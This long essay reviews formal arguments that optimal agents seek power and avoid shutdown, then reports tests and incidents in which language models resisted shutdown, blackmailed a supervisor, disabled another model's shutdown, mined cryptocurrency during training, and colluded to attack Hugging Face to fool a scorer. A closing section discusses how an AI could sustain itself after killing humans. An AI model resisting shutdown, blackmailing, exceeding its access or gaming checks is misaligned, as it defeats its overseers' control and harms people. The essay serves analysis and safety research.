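The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of regions strips the island because its goal doesn't include the people who live there. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) did not assume a particular goal. They considered the goals an agent could have in a simple world and found that, in many such worlds, most goals make it best to stay switched on and keep options open. But their theorems don't cover resources or other agents, so it remains a conjecture that staying switched on would lead an agent to compete with people.

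### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from rewards. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A reward function assigns each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects the largest possible total reward. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

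In their main example, an agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down, and it can't reverse this choice. Each room has two corners. In the right room, the agent can stay in either corner forever or move between them. In the left room, it can stay forever in the lower corner but must leave the upper one at the next step. The shutdown state leads only to itself.

Turner and colleagues measure power, the ability to achieve a range of goals, with this formula for a state s:

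POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent receives one state's reward forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. In the right room, it can stay in whichever of two corners has the higher reward, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. In the lower corner of the left room, a very patient agent has power of about 7/12, because it can collect the upper corner's reward only at every other step.

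### What counts as most goals

These figures depend on the assumption about rewards. For an agent known to value nothing except shutdown, the shutdown state has the most power. To avoid relying on one such assumption, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its values among the states in every possible way. They call a claim true for "most" reward functions if, whichever function they start from, at least as many shuffled versions count for it as against it.

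Their first theorem is that, for most reward functions, a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer. An option here is a pattern of how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The right room has a copy of every pattern in the left room, with the states relabelled, and also lets the agent settle in the upper corner.

Under the second theorem, one action is optimal at least as often as another if it leads to a copy of everything the other leads to, provided the agent can't reach either set of states by some other route.

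The proof swaps each state in the left room with its counterpart in the right. Whenever going left was strictly better before the swap, going right is strictly better after it. Every shuffled version that favours the left room is therefore paired with one that favours the right, so the versions favouring the left can never outnumber those favouring the right.

In some versions, a patient agent chooses the right room both before and after the swap. If the upper right corner is worth 10, the lower left corner 6 and everything else nothing, the agent goes right. After the swap, the upper left corner is worth 10 and the lower right 6, but the agent still goes right because moving back and forth in the left room brings an average of only 5.

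### The simplest count

A simpler calculation gives the chance of avoiding shutdown. Suppose shutdown is one outcome, staying on gives the agent a choice of n others, and whichever outcome it picks lasts for ever. If the rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is best with probability 1/(n + 1), and staying on is best with probability

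n/(n + 1).

The two rooms contain three places where the agent can stay forever, so n is 3 and the probability is 3/4. The agent can also move back and forth in the left room, which raises the probability slightly. Shuffling also gives 3/4. There are 24 ways to assign the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the three places and the shutdown state, and in 18 of them one of the places gets the 3.

Turner and colleagues showed that avoiding shutdown is best in the long run for at least half of the shuffled versions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises that share to at least three-quarters for the two-room world.

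The probability approaches 1 as n grows. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state that never changes, while one who escapes can still reach thousands of long-run patterns of play. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. In the simple count, that corresponds to n = 999,999.

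The action that leads to more power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a position with power 3/4 and access to three final states, while another leads to a position with power 2/3 and access to only two of those three. With random rewards, the second action is optimal two-thirds of the time, because for most goals the more powerful position is on a longer route to the best final state.

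### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues bring up resources only when they discuss what their results might mean. They conjecture that very patient agents with optimal policies would tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of any other agents around them. They add that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power leads to disempowering others.

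A larger model could include resources, for example by recording in each state who controls each power station. An agent with more stations might then be able to reach more states. But the theorems would apply only if the agent's new options included a copy of its old ones, which they might not if seizing a power station provoked a war.

The theorems assume that the agent always follows an optimal policy, which can make its power look strange. By this definition, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second formula, which uses the best policy the agent knows. By this formula, an agent that hasn't discovered how to use a position's extra options may have more power in a position with fewer options.

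*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal and that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a chapter extending the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, and that most settings would therefore produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond what they have proved and needs a separate argument.

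### Thorstad's objections and Dreamland

Thorstad argues that the theorems support the wrong premise. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't simply turn off a machine that was already trying to disempower humanity, but the theorems don't establish that a machine would try. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Seeking power in this sense need not amount to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, Thorstad's term for seeking enough power to disempower humanity.

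He also doubts that the threat would survive a simple fix. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each of them it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has m states in which the agent can stay for ever, the probability that the best outcome lies outside it falls from n/(n + 1) to

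n/(n + m).

With three outcomes outside and 97 inside, 3 per cent of agents choose an outcome outside and 97 per cent choose to count sheep. This follows from the same reasoning that led to the result that three-quarters of agents avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues could accept this result, but then designers could remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all 97 states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but making it means giving up the method of counting states. If the agent values all the Dreamland states alike, Dreamland counts as one outcome and the probability of staying out returns to 3/4. If the agent also sees no difference between the two corners of the right room, n drops to 2 and the probability falls to 2/3.

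Dreamland is no more realistic than an agent with random rewards, and it shouldn't be expected to work as a safeguard for a real system. But it shows that the probability depends on which differences between outcomes matter to the agent. The theorems take a list of states as given, so they can't be used to determine which differences matter.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffled goals have no effect on behaviour. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of those values would have kept it running. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

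Thorstad gives the example of a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, which he values at −100, −150 and −500. Three-quarters of the ways to rearrange these four numbers would make a crime the best choice. With 99 crimes on the list, the figure would be 99 per cent. But he was never likely to acquire the rearranged values, and listing more possible crimes hardly makes him more dangerous. He thinks a superintelligent system could reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its training and capacity for moral learning were imperfect.

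Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They write that an arbitrary reward function should be expected to favour power-seeking only in the absence of other information, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good one, though this may be hard. The disagreement is therefore about how closely training steers an agent's goals. If designers fail to control some part of a goal, the count gives a reason to doubt that this part will happen to favour shutdown. But like Omohundro and Bostrom's reasoning, it can't show how often such errors occur.

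Turner later made a similar point about his own results in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He argues that convergence depends on how a system turns its motivations into plans, and cites his 2022 paper with Tadepalli as the demonstration. The world determines how much success a system gives up by acting safely, but not which plan the system selects. One system might choose the dangerous plan most likely to succeed. Another, with an honest character and an imperfect safety filter, might reject that plan and keep looking until it finds one that is both safe and successful.

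### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what an instrumentally rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more choices later.

The last of these resembles Turner and colleagues' result, and the two-room world shows why it is weaker than it sounds. With random rewards, each of the four places where the agent can remain forever is equally likely to be the best, so no plan has an advantage. Staying on is best three times out of four only because three of the four plans begin with it.

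The bias against chance can have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent chooses between outcome C, outcome D, and a coin toss between A and B, with each outcome's value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of A and B, which is less likely to be extreme than a single value, so it is the best choice about 29 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent each for C and D.

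Seizing power may give an agent many later choices but also leave a lot to chance. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea whether the bias toward more choices or the bias against chance would be stronger in one such decision. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. Gallow does not count power-seeking as a convergent goal.

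His second bias supports Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals, but that prediction is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### What Tarsney proves about power

Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the claim that agents converge on seeking power. He replaces the discounted sum of rewards with any utility function over final outcomes, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. The agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. It has more power at a given position if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) from there.

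Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random under three conditions: no outcome is favoured in advance, no assignment of utilities is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly cares about some outcomes more than others. He then proves results for four ways in which one position can give more power than another.

| The more powerful position offers | How an agent with random goals chooses between the two |
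|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | It is more likely to choose the powerful position |
| Improvements on the other's lotteries in every direction | It is almost certain to choose the powerful position |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | It is at least as likely to choose the powerful position |
| Improvements on a relabelled copy in every direction | It is more likely to choose the powerful position |

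Survival is roughly an example of the first kind. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, and a surviving agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing capacity are closer to the second kind, because they can raise the chance of success whatever the agent is trying to do. Tarsney warns that this is quite idealised, since generic resources may not help with every goal and most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

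His results also imply that agents may take risks to gain power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.5 if it stays where it is, 0.6 if it reaches a more powerful position, and 0 if it tries and fails. It should try if the chance of failure is below one in six. The acceptable risk depends on how much utility the agent gains from the extra power, which the theorems do not specify.

### Why some options have no ranking

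Often it isn't even clear which of two positions gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of agents with random goals under his three conditions. His proof compares two kinds of control. With ten possible outcomes, it works as follows:

- In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome. The other nine are then equally likely.
- In position B, the agent can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4. The other nine have a probability of 1/12 each.

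An agent that is easy to please likes nine of the outcomes and dislikes one. It prefers position A, where it can rule out the bad outcome and gets an expected utility of 1, to position B, where it gets 11/12. An agent that is hard to please likes only one outcome. It gets 1/9 in position A and 1/4 in position B, so it prefers B. Unless an observer knows something about which sort of agent is more common, the idea of power doesn't help predict the choice.

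Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, removes this difficulty because it includes everything an agent could do in either position. Both agents would get an expected utility of 1. Nobody is likely to have such power, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. He therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of obtaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

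Even then, an agent that already expects to do well has little to gain from absolute power. The easy-to-please agent in position A expects a utility of 1 and has no reason to risk anything for such power, while the hard-to-please agent could raise its expected utility from 1/9 to 1. Tarsney also thinks convergence may reveal little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking more power usually means giving something up.

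An agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, as people and machines might if both needed the same electricity. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power will also have reason to disempower others.

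Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to know how likely such an agent would be to try to gain power when success is doubtful and failure would leave it much worse off. Calculating this would require a well-founded account of the agent's likely goals, and he does not claim that training produces goals that are anything like random.

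## Tests of self-preservation and resource-seeking in language models

Nobody has trained an agent with the random goals that Tarsney's theorems assume. Any goals a language model has come from its training and its users' instructions. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested what such models do when they face shutdown or run short of resources. Two development teams also found that their own agents had broken out of the limits set for them. Some models did roughly what Omohundro predicted his chess robot would do, but his argument is not the only possible explanation.

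Four explanations compete, and each suggests a different change that ought to make the behaviour stop.

| Explanation | What produces the behaviour | A change that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | The model works out that surviving or holding resources will help it reach a goal | Make survival or resources useless for the goal |
| Imitation | The model continues a familiar kind of story, such as one about a computer that refuses to be switched off | Remove the story's cues, or train the model on different stories |
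| Obedience | The model tries to do the task a user gave it and misjudges which instruction comes first | State which instruction comes first |
| Training rewards | Training rewarded similar actions, so the model repeats them even where they are no use | Train a copy without those rewards |

The explanations can overlap. A model that keeps itself running to finish a user's task is both obeying the user and reasoning instrumentally, and it may have learned to reason that way because training rewarded finishing tasks.

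### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known shutdown tests come from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

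When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent when the prompt explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad does not find the first result surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and when the models were plainly instructed to allow shutdown, the remaining resistance came largely from one of the 13. He suggests that the results for the other twelve might count as evidence against widespread resistance.

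*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind, examines the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out during a similar test. Google DeepMind ran each version of the test 1,000 times and counted how often the model complied at once.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt warns of a possible shutdown and says to comply | 84% |
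| The prompt also puts shutdown before all other instructions | 100% |
| The prompt adds that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

The 7 per cent failure rate overstates how often the model resisted shutdown, because Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its answers first. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. In some runs the model had stopped issuing commands because it took this to be the way to accept shutdown, so the clarified prompt also told it to keep requesting problems.

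The same clarified prompts removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Finding no resistance in 1,000 runs suggests that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for that exact set-up. Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well when the DeepMind team tried them.

In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original version, its output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. With the advance warning, Gemini failed to comply in far fewer runs, but its output raised this possibility in 89 per cent of them.

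Google DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does, although a mild preference for survival remains possible. This is strong evidence against survival as a final goal, because a model with that goal should have resisted being wiped even after its last answer. It is weaker evidence against instrumental reasoning. If a model's only goal is to finish a maths test, survival is no longer useful once the test is over, so Bostrom's argument also implies that the model will comply.

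One of the researchers and a reader debated this point in the comments on the post. The researcher distinguished narrow convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, from a general tendency to preserve itself that training might instil. The researcher thought instruction-following and narrow convergence were enough to explain the results fully, though the results did not rule out a general tendency. The reader replied that no further kind of convergence is needed, because a model that thought harder would see that shutdown would interfere with many more tasks and could act on the same reasoning each time.

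The clarified prompt cannot show whether unclear instructions caused the resistance, because it also changes what the user wants. A better test would keep the instructions unambiguous and make finishing the task more important. BlueDot Impact's small one-week replication leaves open whether resistance would return then. Researchers could also train a goal into a model and then threaten to shut it down, with no task in the prompt. If the model resisted, its instructions could not be the reason.

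### Blackmail and the protection of other models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study also tested models from other companies in such scenarios. Passages reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) report that models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to cause harm, including corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to death. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning and ruled out confusion or error. It knew of no such case in real use at the time.

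Blackmail to prevent a shutdown is the kind of behavior instrumental convergence predicts. But the emails present the shutdown threat alongside a guilty secret, and a person asked to continue the story might well choose blackmail too. A model trained on a great deal of fiction could produce the same ending even if it had no goal of avoiding shutdown.

The Jerusalem Post, citing TechCrunch, also reports that models often disobeyed explicit instructions not to act harmfully and behaved worse when they concluded that the situation was real. Unclear instructions do not easily explain the disobedience. The worse behavior in situations the models judged real is evidence against the idea that they were merely playing along with a test, though a model that calls the situation real might just be more immersed in the role-play.

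Anthropic came to favour imitation as the explanation. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company traces the behaviour to internet text and fiction that portray AI systems as deceptive and bent on survival. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) return to the blackmail cases in *Teaching Claude Why* and call them egregiously misaligned. The Next Web (2026) describes the remedy as new training text in which fictional AI characters face similar dilemmas, choose differently and explain the values behind their choice. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the evaluation.

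The remedy shows that stories can change the behaviour, but not that stories caused it. A model that arrived at blackmail by reasoning might also stop after training on good examples. A score of zero on one evaluation also doesn't rule out other misconduct. A follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog describes agents in simulated workplaces that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting as a go-between.

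Another finding supports obedience as an explanation for this behavior. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team removed wording that stressed the importance of the goal from such test prompts. The risk that a model would scheme or commit sabotage to preserve itself then dropped to almost nothing. The team also noted that businesses almost never use such wording.

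Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave models the chance to prevent another model's shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model. Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts did not emphasise tasks or goals.

This result fits instrumental convergence poorly because another model's survival does not obviously help Gemini with anything. Stories about loyalty, or training that rewards cooperation, could explain it more easily. Researchers could check by varying the other model's usefulness separately from its past friendliness. If the behavior is instrumental, usefulness should matter more.

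### Two agents and no food

Sugarscape is a computer model from the 1990s in which simple agents search a grid for food. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a similar world and had language models control the agents. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and it died when it had none left. The prompts described the world and the available actions, which included attacking another agent to take its energy, but included no instruction to survive.

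In the harshest trials, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. One attacker reasoned that taking its neighbour's energy might be the only way to survive, and sent an apology before attacking.

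The attack makes sense for an agent that wants to live, because it would last 20 steps if it stayed still and could double that by stealing another 20 units. But these agents had no task that survival would help them complete, so their behaviour cannot be instrumental in Bostrom's sense unless the models already had some other goal. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that training on large amounts of text gives models survival-oriented habits. This is close to the imitation explanation, since a world of starving agents that can attack each other resembles many games and stories.

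When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. The energy on the grid had not changed, so a model reasoning only from its supplies should have behaved the same way.

The attack and sharing rates may come from only six trials per model and prompt, since they are all multiples of one-sixth. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under one prompt and one of six under the other. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

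In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the path crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied in both conditions. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as putting survival before the task. But an agent that expects to die before reaching the treasure has a reason to turn back even if its only goal is to deliver the treasure. A version in which the agent dies just after delivering it would separate the two explanations.

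### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The other cases arose outside planned tests. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a programming agent that its developers trained on Alibaba Cloud servers. The cloud firewall reported a burst of violations from these servers, including attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The developers found in the logs that the agent had started the commands itself. It had diverted processors from training and used them to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, which the developers considered the most striking instance. The agent had not been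 prompted to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

*Let It Flow* describes an agent that mined cryptocurrency, and calls the agent's actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. Money helps with almost any goal, so the mining could be an example of instrumental convergence. For Bostrom, however, an instrumental action has to serve a goal, and the developers do not identify one. Their account also omits the number of episodes, the amount mined, the destination of the money and the agent's reasoning.

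Imitation could produce the same behaviour. Intruders often install cryptocurrency mining software on servers they break into, and the software and reports about it are public, so an agent trained on code and internet text has probably seen many examples. Reinforcement learning could then have strengthened the habit by accident, because when an agent succeeds at a task, training can reinforce useless steps along with the useful ones. Obedience is the least likely explanation, because nobody asked the agent to mine.

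The developers could test these explanations with saved copies of ROME from different stages of training. If the copy from before reinforcement learning already mined cryptocurrency, imitation would be the better explanation. If mining became more common during training, rewards would be a likelier cause. To test for instrumental reasoning, they could compare how often the agent mined in tasks where it could spend money and tasks where it could not, and check whether it ever tried to keep or use what it had mined.

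### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, left a much fuller record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research and examined about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw, but an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into that way. Agents that were meant to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

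By then, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without using the specified flaw. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way, so they looked for a way to fool it, hoping to find clues on Hugging Face's servers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the scorer did not read transcripts, and the agents could have got full marks just by submitting their answers.

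Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The researchers did not check these labels carefully. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on an internal research model.

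This is the best evidence of instrumental reasoning among these cases, because the agents wrote down how access to outside systems might help them pass. Their interest also depended on whether the access seemed useful. One leading agent sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's servers and the practice programs, then seemed to lose interest when they found none. But many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, hoping to find something useful.

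Unclear instructions explain little of the agents' behaviour. The prompt said that an agent would fail unless it used the specified flaw, and many agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, but very few held back. Obedience may still have contributed, because agents also took orders from one another. A researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether this explained their behaviour.

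The agents' behavior counts against a survival drive. Several risked or ended their own runs in experiments that could help the others. One had a large budget left but believed that the scorer would already reject its answer, so it reasoned that giving up its run was rational. Survival has no instrumental value for an agent that cannot complete its task, so Bostrom's argument does not predict that such an agent will try to preserve itself. It is harder to explain in this way why agents helped strangers with their tasks, and training for cooperation fits that behavior better.

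Whether training rewards caused the behaviour remains largely untested. Rewarding a system for passing scores on impossible tasks could teach it to look for any way to pass. OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If runs that used the boards earned more reward, training would have reinforced the practice. Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model, and their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

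In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot. A reader of the post offers the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped. The two views are compatible, because a system can be dangerous while only trying to finish its task, as Omohundro argues with his example of a chess-playing robot.

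### Resources for one task or for any task

Models have sought resources for the task at hand, and the Hugging Face attack is the clearest example. None of these cases shows a model building up resources for open-ended use, which Bostrom expects a superintelligence to do.

A few cases come closer to resource accumulation than others. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents with a broader interest in infrastructure and credentials wanted more than the answer to a single problem, and some of them hoped to increase the whole group's abilities. Still, the group's main projects were aimed at passing the same test. ROME's cryptocurrency mining could have been accumulation, but nobody can tell without knowing what the money was for.

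In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. However, it had little else to do, and agents run by GPT-4.1-mini largely stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce.

Researchers could test directly whether an agent accumulates resources by giving it a job that needs ten hours of computing time and letting it reserve either ten hours or a thousand at no extra cost. An agent that seeks resources only for the job has no reason to take much more than ten hours, and should release any unused hours when it finishes. An agent that accumulates resources would take the thousand and try to keep them. Researchers would have to state clearly what the agent may take, disguise the test so that it does not resemble a story about a greedy machine, and repeat it with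 copies of the agent from different stages of training.

Outsiders can rarely do this with the most capable models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Access to the models' internal workings would also help. Clark (2026) concedes in *The Veto Variable* that nobody yet knows whether the most advanced models represent shutdown as a cost.

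Seeking resources for a single task is less alarming than accumulating them without limit, because the agent's reason for seeking them ends with the task. This limit protects people less as tasks get longer. An agent that runs a company for years could benefit from more money and computing capacity at almost any point, and its task might never end. The agents in these incidents took computing time, data and credentials on machines that people powered and repaired, and people could still cut the agents off.

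## Whether machines could survive without humans

Even a very capable AI system would need electricity and working chips, and today it would depend on people for both. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI system would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post from the research group AI Impacts, concludes that in a world like the present one, an AI system that killed everyone would not survive either (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform society).

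### From the power station to the chip

Without humans, electricity would probably fail first. *Extinction Attacks*, a blog essay about what an AI would lose by wiping out humanity, estimates that the system would have to take over generating power and maintaining the grid within hours or days. Power stations also contain many parts that break, and the factories that make replacements need power and spare parts of their own.

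The chips that run AI systems wear out. AI Impacts puts their lifetime at about five to seven years. Suppose a system has 600,000 chips of evenly spread ages, and each chip lasts six years. It loses 100,000 a year, so without replacements it has 300,000 left after three years and none after six. To stay the same size, it has to make 100,000 new chips every year.

Making AI chips takes a long chain of industries. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026), a map of this chain, starts with mines for rare earths, gallium and quartz, most of them in a handful of countries. Plants then refine the quartz into ultra-pure silicon, and chip factories etch transistors into it. The blogger dnhkng adds in *Silicon Leash* that a chip factory needs nearly dust-free rooms, millions of gallons of purified water a day and constant deliveries of hundreds of speciality chemicals.

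A system that controlled all these plants might still not know how to run them. According to AI Impacts, much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship and experience. Other organisations have found this knowledge hard to copy.

### Whether the system could prepare

A very capable system might work out how to keep itself running without humans. AI Impacts replies that the system could not be confident of this until it had tried, so if it killed everyone first, its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. Better robots would reduce this risk but not remove it, because the system would still have to learn the work, just as most people have hands that could do a chip engineer's work but would have to learn the job.

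The system could practise in advance, but people would notice a machine making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than one hiding its aims. AI Impacts sees a danger that people will arrange the practice themselves, for instance by asking a system to show that it can design von Neumann probes, the self-copying spacecraft in Bostrom's argument. The system could also enslave or persuade the workers it needs, but it would need cooperation from people all over the world, which is harder to get than cooperation from a small group it had picked.

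A reader of the post objected that it never treats the problem as something to solve, as an AI system would, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. For instance, the system in the example could run only 60,000 of its chips and keep the rest switched off as spares. If unused chips didn't age, the supply would last 30 years instead of six. The system would also use about a tenth of the electricity, which solar panels and batteries might be able to supply. It would do far less computing and would still need robots to replace failed parts, but it would have decades to learn how to make chips.

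One reader on the forum LessWrong argued that a system able to kill everyone in an instant would already have made itself independent of humans, because such a good planner would be unlikely to overlook that need. Another suggested that the system might invent chips that are simpler to make, or control a fraction of today's workers with implants. This second reader expected the fastest and least resource-intensive route to independence to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

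These replies suggest that a capable system would avoid the mistake of killing everyone while it still needs them, and that it might not need people for as long as AI Impacts implies.

### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had already turned the thought experiment into a milestone that people could forecast. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a population of AI systems and its infrastructure as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

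To survive without humans, AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. At first they could run more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient, but in time they would have to mine quartz, manufacture chips, and construct buildings and power plants. To last for centuries, they would also have to find new materials when the old ones ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

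Whether AI is self-sufficient depends on both how capable the software is and what people have built. An AI system that could run a power station through robots is not self-sufficient if nobody has built the robots. Cotra expects the gap between what AI could do and what has been built to close quickly. She doubts that, once the systems were capable enough, regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. In January 2026 she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

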